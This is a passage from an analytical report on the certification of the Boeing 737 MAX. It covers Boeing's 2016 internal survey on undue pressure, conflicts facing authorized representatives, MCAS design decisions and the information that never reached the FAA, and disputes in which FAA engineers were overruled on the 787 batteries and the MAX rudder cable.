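The pressure on factory workers was separate from the pressure on authorized representatives. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX, warned his superiors in June 2018 that exhausted workers were bypassing established processes to keep up with the schedule. The FAA had approved the design more than a year earlier, and House staff found no evidence that the production problems he raised contributed to either crash. When DeFazio cited Pierson's email at the hearing as a sign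 that Boeing had done little about pressure on representatives, John Hamilton, Boeing's chief engineer, replied that as far as he knew Pierson was not one. Hamilton's objection was reasonable, and better evidence about the representatives was already on the screen in the hearing room.

### The survey of November 2016

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed members of its ODA unit about undue pressure. By 28 November it had 523 replies. Boeing summarized them in a set of slides, "Undue Pressure: Key Learnings and Next Steps", which a whistleblower gave to the House committee. The U.S. House of Representatives printed the slides in its hearing record. Boeing reported these shares of agreement:

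| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| "I understand the process for reporting undue pressure" | 97% |
| "I understand what is and what is not undue pressure" | 93% |
| "I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure" | 39% |
| "I have experienced undue pressure beyond my direct reporting structure" | 24% |
| Comfortable raising potential undue pressure with "my management" | 90% |
| Comfortable raising it with Boeing's safety and airworthiness group | 92% |
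| Comfortable raising it with the ODA administrators | 90% |
| "I am confident the process will effectively address the issue raised" | 82% |
| "I am concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure" | 29% |
| Treated fairly and professionally by the FAA | 98% |

The results slide gives the number of replies but not the number of people Boeing surveyed. If the company sent the survey to the whole unit of about 1,500, roughly a third answered. People who had faced pressure may have been more eager to reply than their colleagues, or more afraid to, so the percentages may be too high or too low for the whole unit. Some respondents complained that they wanted a "neutral" answer, which suggests that people with no firm view had to choose a side.

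Boeing also asked the 39 percent who reported potential undue pressure, about 204 people, how often they had faced it. Of these, 20 percent said once, 65 percent a few times, 11 percent several times and 4 percent frequently. Most had therefore faced it occasionally, but about 30 people, or 6 percent of all respondents, had faced it several times or more.

In their comments, respondents attributed the pressure to high workload and the schedule. They said it often came from more senior managers, while their direct managers tended to understand what undue pressure was. They also cited confusion when one person served both as a representative and as a technical expert for Boeing. Some said that representatives dealt with such situations themselves and had no need to report them. If that was common, Boeing's official records would have understated the pressure.

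In the same slides, Boeing noted that managers and representatives had different ideas of what counted as undue pressure, and it planned to improve the definition in its training. It defined the term as "unwarranted, excessive, or unjustifiable force, coercion, or bullying", and gave examples that ranged from intimidation to a lack of time for the work. Managers could also apply undue pressure by using pay reviews as a threat, or by "shopping" for a unit member who would agree to the finding they wanted. People who answered yes may therefore have meant anything from a threat to an impossible deadline. A deadline could damage a finding as well, because a representative without enough time to check the data may approve a mistake in good faith.

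### What the percentages measured

The 39 percent agreed that they encountered situations where they *perceived potential* undue pressure. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure dropped both qualifications when they wrote that 39 percent believed they "had experienced undue pressure". At the hearing, García raised the figure to "over 40 percent of employees". The closest survey response to the staff's wording came from the 24 percent, about 126 people, who said they had *experienced* undue pressure, but only from outside their own reporting line. Boeing's slides give no separate figure for respondents who were sure they had faced undue pressure from their own managers.

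News coverage was even less precise. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, which relied on *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that about one in three respondents had felt potential undue pressure from managers over safety approvals. That figure falls between the 29 percent and the 39 percent and matches neither. The 29 percent were concerned about what might happen if they reported pressure, and some of them may never have experienced any. Business Insider, also citing the *Journal*, described them as engineers whose managers had pressed them to certify systems they had designed themselves. The idea of certifying one's own work probably came from Boeing's separate warning that "conflict can occur" when representatives develop a proposal and then approve it.

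The survey also doesn't measure pressure on the MAX specifically. Bloomberg noted that the respondents worked on a range of airliners. In their comments, they singled out the 787 and Boeing's services business, known as CAS. House staff introduced the survey by saying that undue influence affected many employees who worked on the MAX. Some of those employees were surely among the 523 respondents, but the published results don't show whether they reported more or less pressure than their colleagues.

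At the hearing, Muilenburg emphasized the survey's more favorable answers, saying that more than 90 percent of respondents were comfortable raising issues and 97 percent knew how to do so. He also said that Boeing had conducted the survey on its own initiative and shared the results with the FAA. The decision to ask about pressure counts somewhat in Boeing's favor, since it suggests the company wanted to know about it. According to Bloomberg, however, Boeing did not include the survey in the documents it gave the committee.

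The reassuring and worrying answers were also more compatible than either side acknowledged. If everyone answered every question, at least 19 percent of respondents were both comfortable raising pressure with their management and concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The comments suggest that an engineer might trust a sympathetic manager but not know who else would read a formal complaint.

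Muilenburg told the committee that Boeing did not tolerate retaliation and that he knew of no employee who had suffered it for reporting issues on the MAX to FAA staff, but he promised to check. Even if no employee had suffered retaliation, fear of it could have kept people quiet. The problem persisted in 2019, when 44 percent of the safety engineers in another internal survey reported undue pressure and 37 percent were concerned about retaliation, according to The Spokesman-Review.

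Around the time of the 2016 survey, between August 2016 and January 2017, FAA staff interviewed about 50 representatives. Undue pressure was one of the main subjects. According to Boeing's slides, the FAA made no formal findings, came across no instances of undue pressure "that were not addressed", and thought the representatives understood the reporting process well.

This is consistent with the survey, because the FAA was looking for cases that Boeing had failed to deal with, while the survey also counted pressure that a representative had resisted alone. The FAA interviewed only about one representative in 30. They spoke to an FAA official in person, which may have made them less frank than in a written survey, or more frank if they trusted the FAA more than their employer. The interviews gave the agency an early opportunity to learn how common the problem was, and it was satisfied with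 what it heard.

### One engineer on both sides

Boeing acknowledged in its slides that it often had the same engineer both show compliance and find compliance. It said that many representatives were assigned to develop showings of compliance.

Boeing's senior engineers were best able to find new and cheaper ways to show that a design met a rule, and development programs were, in the company's words, "aggressive about challenging the status quo". Many of these engineers were also authorized representatives. Boeing found that the lines between their roles "frequently blurred", and that conflict was most likely when they were developing a new method.

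Suppose a Boeing engineer devises an analysis to replace an expensive test. The engineer's colleagues adopt it, the program saves money, and someone must then decide, on the FAA's authority, whether the analysis proves what the test would have proved. If the same engineer makes that decision, they may not be skeptical enough, even without threats from a manager, because most people find it hard to doubt their own good ideas.

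Boeing described a gray area between the duties of a representative and those of a lead engineer, even when different people held the two roles. It listed "transitional" duties, such as advising colleagues on how to fix an inadequate showing of compliance. Good advice improves the airplane and saves time, but a representative who has told a colleague what to submit may find it awkward to reject the result.

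An engineer's annual goals could cause the same trouble. Boeing's example of a badly chosen goal required a person with both roles to "ensure compliance to all applicable FARs", the federal aviation regulations. This could make the engineer's performance review depend on the airplane passing, when a representative is supposed to be equally free to say that it does not. Boeing advised managers to have someone else show compliance, to keep the two roles separate in such goals, and to consider having representatives report to someone independent of the airplane program.

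Representatives, too, were advised to raise possible conflicts early, consult one another, and be able to explain why a proposal was not viable. They were also to understand that the company could take a rejected proposal to the FAA. This right of appeal was reasonable, because a representative can be wrong, but it was rather one-sided, since representatives did not have the same open access to the FAA.

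The best-documented individual case comes from another company. Richard Kucera, an engineer at GE Aviation, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he was responsible for conformity tests of the GE9X jet engine on the FAA's behalf, while GE also assigned him to prepare engines to pass those tests. A conformity test checks that the item being inspected matches its approved drawings. In the committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), which its Democratic staff wrote, Kucera says that the arrangement "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

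The committee's staff interviewed Kucera and six other named whistleblowers several times each over some months. His account is one side of a dispute with a former employer and does not show what happened at Boeing, but it suggests that the problem could arise at any company that performed the FAA's work under the ODA program, whatever its culture. There is less need to rely on a whistleblower for Boeing, because the company described the conflict in its own training material.

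### Managers outside the unit

The ODA unit had its own managers, who were known to the FAA and whose duties were listed in an approved manual. But engineers also had ordinary bosses, and airplane programs had leaders whose wishes were well known. Someone outside the unit could pressure a representative without holding a position covered by FAA rules.

The clearest case at Boeing comes from South Carolina, where the company assembles the 787. The FAA alleged that from 2017 to 2019 members of the ODA unit there reported to managers outside the approved ODA structure, and that this exposed them to undue pressure. In a separate case, the FAA alleged that Boeing pressured or interfered with unit members during an inspection to decide whether one 787-9 was fit to fly.

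Neither case concerned the MAX. The survey's respondents had named the 787 as an area of concern in 2016, and the Senate whistleblower report also discusses that program. Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer, told the Senate Commerce Committee that neither Boeing nor the FAA had adequately dealt with his warnings that some work by 787 suppliers did not meet requirements. The committee's staff attributed the 787's quality problems partly to schedule pressure on production workers. So the strongest evidence of pressure on Boeing's representatives comes from a different airplane, which the same ODA unit had helped to certify. This evidence makes similar pressure on the MAX more believable, but does not establish that representatives were pressured over any particular finding about MCAS.

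Boeing can hardly excuse the South Carolina allegations by saying it failed to foresee the problem. In slides that appear to date from early 2017, the company recommended considering an independent line of reporting. It promised other improvements by the second quarter of that year, including an electronic system for tracking complaints and a process that would let anyone, not just the person affected, report a concern. According to the FAA, the improper structure in South Carolina was in place from later that year. In October 2019, seven months after the second MAX crash, Muilenburg announced that Boeing's representatives would join a new safety organization under the chief engineer, which he said would make them more independent of the airplane programs.

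### What the FAA did about it

A clause in the December 2015 settlement, in force from January 2016, barred the ODA unit's top two officials from advocating for Boeing. Federal rules already prohibited conflicting duties, but the lead administrator was also a Boeing vice president. When someone in both roles told BASOO that a method was acceptable, an FAA engineer had to know whether this was a judgment made for the FAA or a request from Boeing.

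The clause was narrow for the problem it addressed. Eleven months after it took effect, 90 percent of the survey's respondents were comfortable reporting pressure to the ODA administrators, the group it covered. They complained about senior managers in general, and the clause did not stop the head of an airplane program from advocating for Boeing, which was that manager's job. To protect a representative from the program head, the FAA would have had to limit who could set the representative's workload, goals and pay.

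In the winter of 2016–17 the FAA saw no need for formal findings, but in November 2018 it opened its compliance action over undue pressure. The case was still open in June 2020, after three extensions and two letters of investigation. Throughout that time, the representatives continued to make findings under the arrangement that the FAA was investigating. The FAA could not easily replace the ODA unit because it had nobody else to do the work.

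At the hearing in October 2019, Hamilton gave a more positive account. He said that Boeing regularly trained its managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited the company's response to the survey and agreed with the actions it had taken. The audits he described were probably real, but by then the FAA had also opened its compliance action and sent the first of its two letters, so its agreement can hardly have meant that it considered the problem solved.

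In August 2020 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $1.25 million for putting undue pressure on employees who did safety work on the agency's behalf, David Shepardson of Reuters reported. The proposed fine covered two cases, one about the reporting structure in South Carolina and the other about the inspection of the 787-9. Two months earlier, Boeing had announced that it had created an organization to handle all investigations of safety concerns and alleged pressure. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to settle both cases for $1.21 million, slightly more than it would have owed Southwest for each MAX if the airline's pilots had needed simulator training.

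## What did authorized representatives know about the 737 MAX that the FAA did not?

Both pressure cases that Boeing settled in 2021 concerned the 787. On the MAX, the best evidence about authorized representatives concerns what they knew and whom they told. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identified four matters that representatives knew about and did not raise with the FAA. In a fifth case, a representative asked Boeing colleagues whether one faulty sensor could cause MCAS to activate wrongly, and the question did not go beyond them. Four of these five cases are about MCAS, and their importance depends on what the software was for and how dangerous engineers thought a malfunction would be.

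### The purpose of MCAS and the redesign of 2016

In the 1960s, when many passengers boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage in by hand, Boeing designed the 737 to sit low. The engines on the 737s before the MAX cleared the ground by only 17 inches. The MAX's larger engines did not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher. As a result, if pilots added thrust when the nose was already high, it rose further, bringing the wings closer to a stall, a dangerous loss of lift.

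The change also affected a certification test called a wind-up turn, which pilots fly at high speed and a high angle of attack. FAA rules require the airplane to handle smoothly, but on the MAX the pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings but found them unsatisfactory and chose software instead. The software, MCAS, corrected the feel of the column by moving the stabilizer to push the nose down.

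The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force passed set limits, which normally doesn't happen on an airline flight. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign that let MCAS act at those speeds. It could now move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

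Neither version of MCAS compared the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors. Each used one sensor per flight, alternating between flights. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS could push the nose down, and do so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing could have copied the safer version it already had on the Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power over it. A tanker pilot could also stop it by pulling back on the stick.

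Teal told House staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, although he did not supervise any: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". These two features made the software dangerous, though a chief engineer can't check every detail of an airliner. After the redesign, Boeing did not reanalyze what would happen if one or more faults affected MCAS.

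### How engineers grade a failure

Engineers grade each possible failure by its worst likely effect, and airliner designers generally work to these limits:

| Grade | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | The crew's workload rises noticeably, or the airplane loses a significant part of its safety margin | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | The crew may no longer be able to cope reliably, and a few people could die | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
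| Catastrophic | Many people die, usually because the airplane crashes | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

There is also a non-numerical requirement that no single faulty part should cause a catastrophic failure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes this principle from an FAA circular on smaller airplanes, but airliner designers follow it too. This is why important systems usually have a second sensor, computer or power supply.

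A failure's severity grade often depends on what the pilots do. In May 2014 Boeing engineers and pilots discussed what would happen if MCAS failed to switch on when needed. One of them wrote in an email summary that the failure was "minor" if the crew got a warning and "major" if they didn't. Boeing had sketched an MCAS warning light in November 2012 but later dropped it and used the existing "speed trim fail" light instead. Neither light was meant for the opposite fault, in which MCAS switched on when it shouldn't.

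The grade for that fault depended on how quickly the pilots would recognize the problem and act. FAA guidance assumes that they respond within four seconds. MCAS can do only limited harm in that time, so an engineer who accepts the assumption can give the fault a fairly mild grade. If the pilots take longer, the same fault can be much worse.

### The 2013 decision on how to describe MCAS

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call the new MCAS software. "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost," one of them wrote in the company's tracking database, because manuals and training would have to change. The entry included a proposal to look into dropping the name MCAS and describing the software as "revised speed trim", since speed trim was an existing 737 function that also moved the stabilizer automatically. About two weeks earlier, Teal had included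 MCAS in a list of 14 open issues for senior staff because it might increase the training pilots needed.

The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing. In an email of 7 June, an employee summarized the rest of the plan: "Externally we would communicate it is an addition to Speed Trim." The employee explained that if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". The group also agreed to make its presentation to European regulators match this description.

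The group asked an authorized representative who worked on the autopilot whether the strategy was acceptable, and the representative agreed that it was. House staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA. No rule required the representative to do so, and the description was technically accurate, since MCAS is part of the speed trim system. But one of the strategy's stated purposes was to avoid additional certification work, and the representative was supposed to act for the FAA, which would otherwise have required that work.

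Boeing disputed this account in a letter to the committee on 3 September 2020. Its chief counsel for regulatory and legislative affairs wrote that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, by name and as a "new" system. According to the letter, the 2013 discussion ended with a decision to keep using the name MCAS, and the team's manager agreed.

The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure answered that the letter had left out half of the decision, which was to use the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. The staff acknowledged that some of Boeing's communications with the FAA had described MCAS as new and that no senior officials had attended the meeting, and they did not accuse the company of hiding the software's existence. Their complaint was about emphasis, and on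 that point their argument is stronger, because the 7 June email gives the reason for the wording. The letter still corrects the popular account that the FAA had never heard of MCAS.

The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA did not review MCAS in more detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. During the certification, the FAA and Boeing worked through 88 *issue papers*, documents on particular features of the airplane. Four dealt with flight controls and two with software, but none specifically addressed MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that the FAA would likely have required an issue paper on MCAS if its technical staff had fully understood the system. That paper would likely have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move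 with the control column.

### The question about a faulty sensor

On 17 December 2015, a Boeing engineer who was also an authorized representative asked in an internal email whether the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor could make MCAS act on false data, or whether the software did any checking. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later released the email. The engineer asked this 15 months before the FAA certified the airplane, when Boeing still had time to connect the second sensor to MCAS.

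The engineer had good reason to ask. These sensors stick out of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. After the crashes, CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment, and Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases of damage on American airplanes since the early 1990s. These counts don't give a failure rate because they don't include hours flown, but they show that an engineer could not treat a bad reading as a remote possibility.

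On 15 June 2016, after a test flight, an engineer, apparently the same one, again asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately". In both crashes, the reading was faulty and MCAS did not shut down.

The colleague may have been thinking of a sensor that fails in a way the computer can detect. On the Lion Air airplane, the sensor kept working but read too high. A computer that reads only one sensor may be unable to tell this error from a nose that really is high. It needs something to compare the reading with, which is what the engineer had asked about in December.

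According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing colleagues largely dismissed the representative's question, and nobody passed it on to the FAA. The representative was not required to report it, and may also have thought there was nothing left to report after hearing that the software already dealt with the problem.

House staff describe the person who asked in June as an authorized representative in one part of their report and as an "AR Advisor" in another. The advisors belonged to the group that passed certification matters to BASOO, the FAA's Boeing office. If the second description is right, the person's job included talking to the FAA, yet they did not pass the question on.

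### The concern about repeated activation

The June 2016 exchange followed a flight on June 13, less than three months after the redesign. During a low-speed maneuver, a Boeing test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the airplane (adjust the stabilizer so that the airplane would fly steadily without constant pressure on the controls). The engineer who had asked about the sensor looked at the flight data, saw that the "ratchiness" of MCAS was making the airplane oscillate, and recommended that Boeing examine it as a *squawk*, the company's term for a reported problem with an airplane. One of the test pilots entered it in the system that tracked squawks until someone resolved them.

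On 16 June another engineer asked whether this was a safety or certification issue. Four days later a colleague answered, "I don't think this is safety," except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". This later happened to both crews as MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing reviewed the matter and found "No real requirement violation". It made minor adjustments to the software, but the representative's concern never reached the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing's test pilots in particular had discounted the representative's worries. They were experienced, and one of them had flown the maneuver himself, so an engineer would have found it hard to insist they were wrong. Unlike airline pilots, they also had the advantage of knowing that MCAS existed.

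The reviewers answered a narrower question than the engineer had asked. The phrase "no real requirement violation" means only that the behavior broke no rule they considered applicable, which leaves open whether an airline crew could handle it. Boeing's own requirement that MCAS not have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" might have applied. Boeing employees had to decide whether a few unwanted movements on a test flight met that description, which was a matter of opinion.

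By this time the redesigned software had reached the flight-test program, and Boeing planned to have FAA pilots fly it the following month. A representative could have asked them to look for the same problem.

### The test pilot who took more than 10 seconds

The most serious case began in 2012, at the start of the MAX program, when MCAS activated when it should not have during a flight simulator session and a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". A Boeing engineer discussed the hazard with two of the company's test pilots in an email on 1 November that year.

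From July 2015, Boeing's engineers included the result in their *coordination sheets*, internal documents that set out the requirements for MCAS. They recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds. They wrote that a reaction slower than 10 seconds was "catastrophic due to the inability to arrest the airplane overspeed", meaning that the airplane picked up too much speed and the pilots could not slow it down in time.

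The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the result in at least six of these coordination sheets, dated from 2015 to 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew about it, and none told the FAA. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of giving the agency any of the sheets and said it was not required to. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the company learned during development that pilots might not quickly diagnose the fault, but did not change the design or the training to address it.

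The two reaction times lead to very different requirements:

| | About 4 seconds | More than 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the figure | FAA guidance, and the typical reaction that Boeing observed | One test pilot in a simulator |
| Boeing's assessment of the failure | Not severe enough to require a second sensor | Catastrophic |
| Highest acceptable probability | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, if hazardous | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
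| May one faulty sensor cause it? | Yes, if this is rare enough | No |

If Boeing had accepted the slower response time as realistic, it would have had to treat a false activation as catastrophic and make it a hundred times rarer than a hazardous failure. A more reliable sensor would not have been enough, because the failure of a single part should not be able to cause a catastrophe.

Boeing could have had MCAS compare both sensors and do nothing if they disagreed. It did add the second sensor after the crashes. It could also have limited MCAS to one activation, reduced its power, or let pilots stop it by pulling back on the control column, as on the tanker. Or it could have told pilots about the software and trained them to recognize a false activation, which might have helped them react faster. But MCAS would still have relied on a single sensor, and the added training would have jeopardized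 the promise that pilots would not need a simulator.

One simulator result is limited evidence. Boeing's four-second figure matched FAA guidance and the company's own test results, so a representative who accepted it was following normal practice. The coordination sheets call the slow case a "scenario", which leaves some doubt about whether the pilot was slow to understand the problem or was trying out a late response. House staff, who had the 2012 email, took it to mean that the pilot was slow. The test also predates the redesign, so it does not directly show how the more powerful version would have behaved at low speed.

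A typical response time is a poor basis for judging a rare disaster, because some crews will always be slower than average. Suppose, for illustration, that false activations happened at the limit for hazardous failures, once in 10 million flight hours, and that one crew in ten took more than 10 seconds to respond. There would then be a catastrophe every 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures allows. Boeing needed to find out how many crews would be slow before accepting the milder grade, especially since one test pilot had been.

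Airline crews also faced a harder task than a test pilot in a simulator. They had never heard of MCAS. On the Lion Air flight, the bad sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced false airspeed and altitude readings. The pilots had to find the cause among several alarms. The FAA did not see the 10-second result. If it had, an FAA engineer might have asked Boeing to repeat the test with ordinary airline pilots and all of these warnings, or might have accepted four seconds, since this was the FAA's own figure.

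The redesign gave Boeing an obvious opportunity to reconsider the old simulator result. The coordination sheet of 30 March 2016, the day Leverkuhn and Teal approved the change, contained both that result and the new limit of 2.5 degrees. Anyone who read it could have asked whether a 10-second reaction time would be more dangerous with four times the stabilizer movement. Teal told House staff that he did not know about the result when he approved the change.

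House staff wrote that Boeing had "concealed" the data, but conceded that the company did not have to share them. There is strong evidence that Boeing failed to tell the FAA about the result, but less evidence that anyone decided to hide it, and engineers kept copying it into documents that their colleagues could read. In its public reply, as quoted in Business Jet Traveler's *House Report Blasts Boeing, FAA for 737 Max Failures*, Boeing did not mention the test. It said it had learned hard lessons from the crashes and "from the mistakes we have made", and pointed to changes in its organization.

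### The alert that did not work

The fifth case is about whether finished airplanes matched their approved design. The MAX was supposed to have an *angle-of-attack disagree alert*, a message telling the crew when its two sensors gave different readings. The software activated the alert only on airplanes with an optional display, so more than 80 percent of the fleet had no working alert.

Boeing blamed its supplier, Collins Aerospace, for the mistake, but Boeing itself had tested and approved the software in July 2015 without noticing. It found the problem in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. An authorized representative agreed to a plan to postpone the repair until 2020, when Boeing expected to introduce a larger model, the MAX 10. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. Collins believed the airlines knew.

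The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the representative did not inform the FAA. Boeing had delivered about 200 MAX airplanes without a working alert by the time of the Lion Air crash, although it delivered the first of them before it discovered the fault. In August 2018, a year after the discovery, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

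The rules on the alert were clearer than in the MCAS cases. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, told the committee in July 2019 that the alert was not needed to meet safety regulations. But it was part of the design the FAA had approved, so Boeing had to install it in working order on every MAX, and the airplanes without it did not match that design. As of September 2020, the committee knew of no action the FAA had taken against Boeing over the alert.

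The representative could reasonably have regarded the broken alert as a minor defect, since Boeing did not class the alert as critical to safety and pilots could fly without it. But people in the unit knew different things, and the defect should have looked more serious to anyone who also knew that MCAS relied on just one of the sensors the alert monitored. On the Lion Air flight before the crash, the captain reported airspeed and altitude disagreements in the maintenance log. A working alert might have directed the mechanics to the sensor that had caused them.

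### The FAA offices that knew, and those that did not

The FAA could have learned about the redesign of MCAS from Boeing's pilots and certification documents as well as from authorized representatives. The information reached one FAA office but not two others.

The FAA's Seattle test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that BASOO did not learn of it until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing had not updated the certification plans, although Teal told House staff that it would have had to. In the last months before certification, the FAA delegated approval of key MCAS safety documents to Boeing.

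The Seattle Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much training pilots needed, was also unaware of the redesign. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the redesign was approved, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the group asking to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual and training material. Boeing told the FAA that the software operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", which described the old version better than the new one. The FAA agreed, and the email later became important in a criminal case against Boeing.

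House staff could not determine whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote, though the timing looks suspicious. He may have been describing the software as he still understood it. If so, some people at Boeing did not know about the redesign either, and Forkner unknowingly misinformed the FAA in his request.

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA about the redesign "on numerous occasions" and that FAA personnel had watched the expanded software operate in flight tests. This may well be true even though the other two offices did not know, because Boeing could tell a test pilot about a new handling feature and leave the training group with the old description. The committee partly blamed the FAA, because no central authority oversaw the whole certification and offices did not reliably coordinate. In July 2017, a BASOO employee told colleagues in the evaluation group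 that the BASOO had not formally coordinated a few changes to a MAX task list with them because of "schedule/availability disconnects".

FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful and did not raise an alarm, which weakens the claim that one more disclosure would have prevented the crashes. But they apparently did not know about the 10-second result or the question about the sensor. Someone at the FAA needed all three facts to see the danger, and the agency lacked two that the representatives knew.

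### Pressure, or a narrow view of the job?

In the three cases where someone had raised a doubt about MCAS, Boeing employees dealt with it internally. A colleague explained that the software would shut down, the test pilots thought a crew could cope, and Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds despite the slower result. Each answer came from people with relevant knowledge, and a busy engineer could accept it in good faith. Engineers who share an office and a deadline often settle questions by asking whoever knows the system best, but a good overseer would have asked for evidence. The FAA's engineers were not included in these discussions.

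Only the 2013 case has direct evidence of commercial pressure, because the employees recorded their concern about costs, certification and training. Even there, nobody is known to have threatened the representative, who may have agreed simply because the description was accurate. Convenience probably played a part in the alert case, since Boeing tied the repair to a future model, but the available evidence does not show that anyone forced the representative to consent.

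The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published no message in which a manager told a representative to keep quiet about the sensor question, the repeated activations or the simulator test. Its staff concluded that representatives had taken "a too-narrow view of compliance requirements". The representatives seem to have seen their job as checking whether the design met the rules, and to have left other concerns to the airplane program. Boeing's 2016 survey suggests that fear may have encouraged this view, but these cases do not show that it did.

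No rule required a representative to report a concern to the FAA, and Boeing's procedures discouraged informal calls. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff reviewed the certification of MCAS and found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but they identified no "noncompliances" in a draft that the FAA never finished.

The five cases do not show how representatives usually behaved, because House investigators were looking for failures and had little reason to record the times when a representative called the FAA or stopped a bad design. The same engineer appears to have raised both the sensor question and the concern about repeated activation. That engineer noticed two of the main causes of the crashes before certification, which supports the argument that company insiders can find problems a visiting official would miss.

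Congress later required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. Such a requirement might well have brought the simulator result to the FAA, because Boeing had it in writing. It is less likely to have helped with the sensor problem, because the engineer who asked about it had been assured that MCAS would shut down.

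## What happened when the FAA's own engineers objected?

There is a written record of several disputes in which the FAA's own engineers objected to Boeing designs. In three disputes that House staff examined, FAA managers sided with Boeing. The engineers were in a stronger position than the authorized representatives, because Boeing didn't pay them and they could speak to FAA managers directly. A representative who objected to a design needed someone at the FAA to take up the objection, and otherwise risked annoying an employer and changing nothing. Few representatives' objections reached the FAA, so it is hard to say how the agency would have treated them.

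### The 787's batteries

The 787 Dreamliner used lithium batteries, which are lighter than the older nickel-cadmium batteries but catch fire more easily. In 2006, one exploded in Arizona during tests of the 787's charging system, and the fire destroyed the supplier's building. The FAA had no rules for such batteries on airliners, so in 2007 it set nine requirements for them, known as *special conditions*.

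In *Statement of G. Michael Collins*, Collins (2019) told the House committee that one FAA engineer feared an uncontrolled battery fire could be catastrophic and proposed a steel enclosure around the battery, vented to the outside of the airplane. FAA managers overruled him. He then worked to change one of the special conditions to make Boeing contain a fire anyway, but managers pushed to delegate 95 percent of the certification to Boeing, including the batteries. Boeing's ODA unit found that the design complied without an enclosure.

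The FAA certified the 787 in August 2011. In January 2013, batteries on two of the airplanes produced fire and smoke, and on 16 January the FAA grounded the fleet. Before the 787 could fly again, the agency made Boeing install a vented steel enclosure like the one the FAA's engineer had proposed.

Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA directorate in charge of the 787's certification, defended the original decision at a hearing in April 2013. He said the FAA had always known about the hazards and "did the best we could under the circumstances" with what was known then. Boeing had designed protections against overcharging, so a manager could have thought a fire was too unlikely to justify an enclosure. Mike Sinnett, Boeing's chief engineer on the 787, said the FAA had examined the battery closely.

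The engineer proposed the enclosure before the fires, using the same knowledge his managers had, which weakens Bahrami's defense. In November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board faulted both Boeing's testing and the FAA's oversight. Collins knew about the dispute but does not say he took part in it, so who overruled whom is less certain than the outcome.

Authorized representatives made the disputed finding. To refuse, they would have had to hold a design their employer wanted to a stricter standard than the FAA's managers did.

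### The 737 MAX's rudder cable

The rudder is the upright surface at the tail that turns an airplane's nose left or right. On the MAX, pilots move it with a cable that debris could cut if an engine broke apart. FAA rules require manufacturers to minimize the danger from such an *uncontained engine failure*. In 1989, fragments from the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 cut the hydraulic lines to the plane's controls, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

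The FAA had accepted the rudder cable on the previous generation of 737s. In a 1997 issue paper, however, it warned Boeing that new engines, such as those later used on the MAX, or more thrust would require another review. It also said that flight controls near the engines should have more backup and separation, though it did not yet require this.

DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, described the later dispute in a letter to the FAA (DeFazio and Larsen, 2019). According to the letter, a manager in the FAA's Transport Airplane Directorate wrote in 2014 that Boeing had not protected the cable adequately. Boeing answered that changes would be impractical and cited possible effects on "resources and program schedules". The directorate found this unacceptable and said it would require protection. But by July 2015 the FAA had drafted an issue paper that gave Boeing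 a chance to establish compliance without changing the design.

FAA specialists sign an issue paper to show that they agree with it. According to DeFazio and Larsen, at least six refused. Collins says all seven technical specialists and the project pilot refused. Two managers signed the paper, as did three engineers whose only role was to make sure the right specialists had seen it.

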